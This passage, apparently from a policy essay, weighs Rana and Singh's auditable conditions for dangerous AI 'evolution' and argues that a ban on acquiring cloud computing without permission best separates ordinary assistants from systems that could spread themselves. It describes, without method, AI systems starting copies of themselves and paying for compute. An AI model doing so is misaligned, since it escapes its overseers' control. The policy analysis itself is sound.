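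An auditor could check most of these conditions, so they are more practical than a general duty to prevent dangerous evolution. But Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much, and a low threshold would cover many products. Any assistant with a saved memory passes on lasting changes, and customers select among assistants whenever they cancel a subscription. Most assistants, however, can't start new copies and pay for the computers to run them. The ban on acquiring cloud computing without permission therefore seems the most useful place to start, since it separates ordinary products from systems that could spread by themselves.
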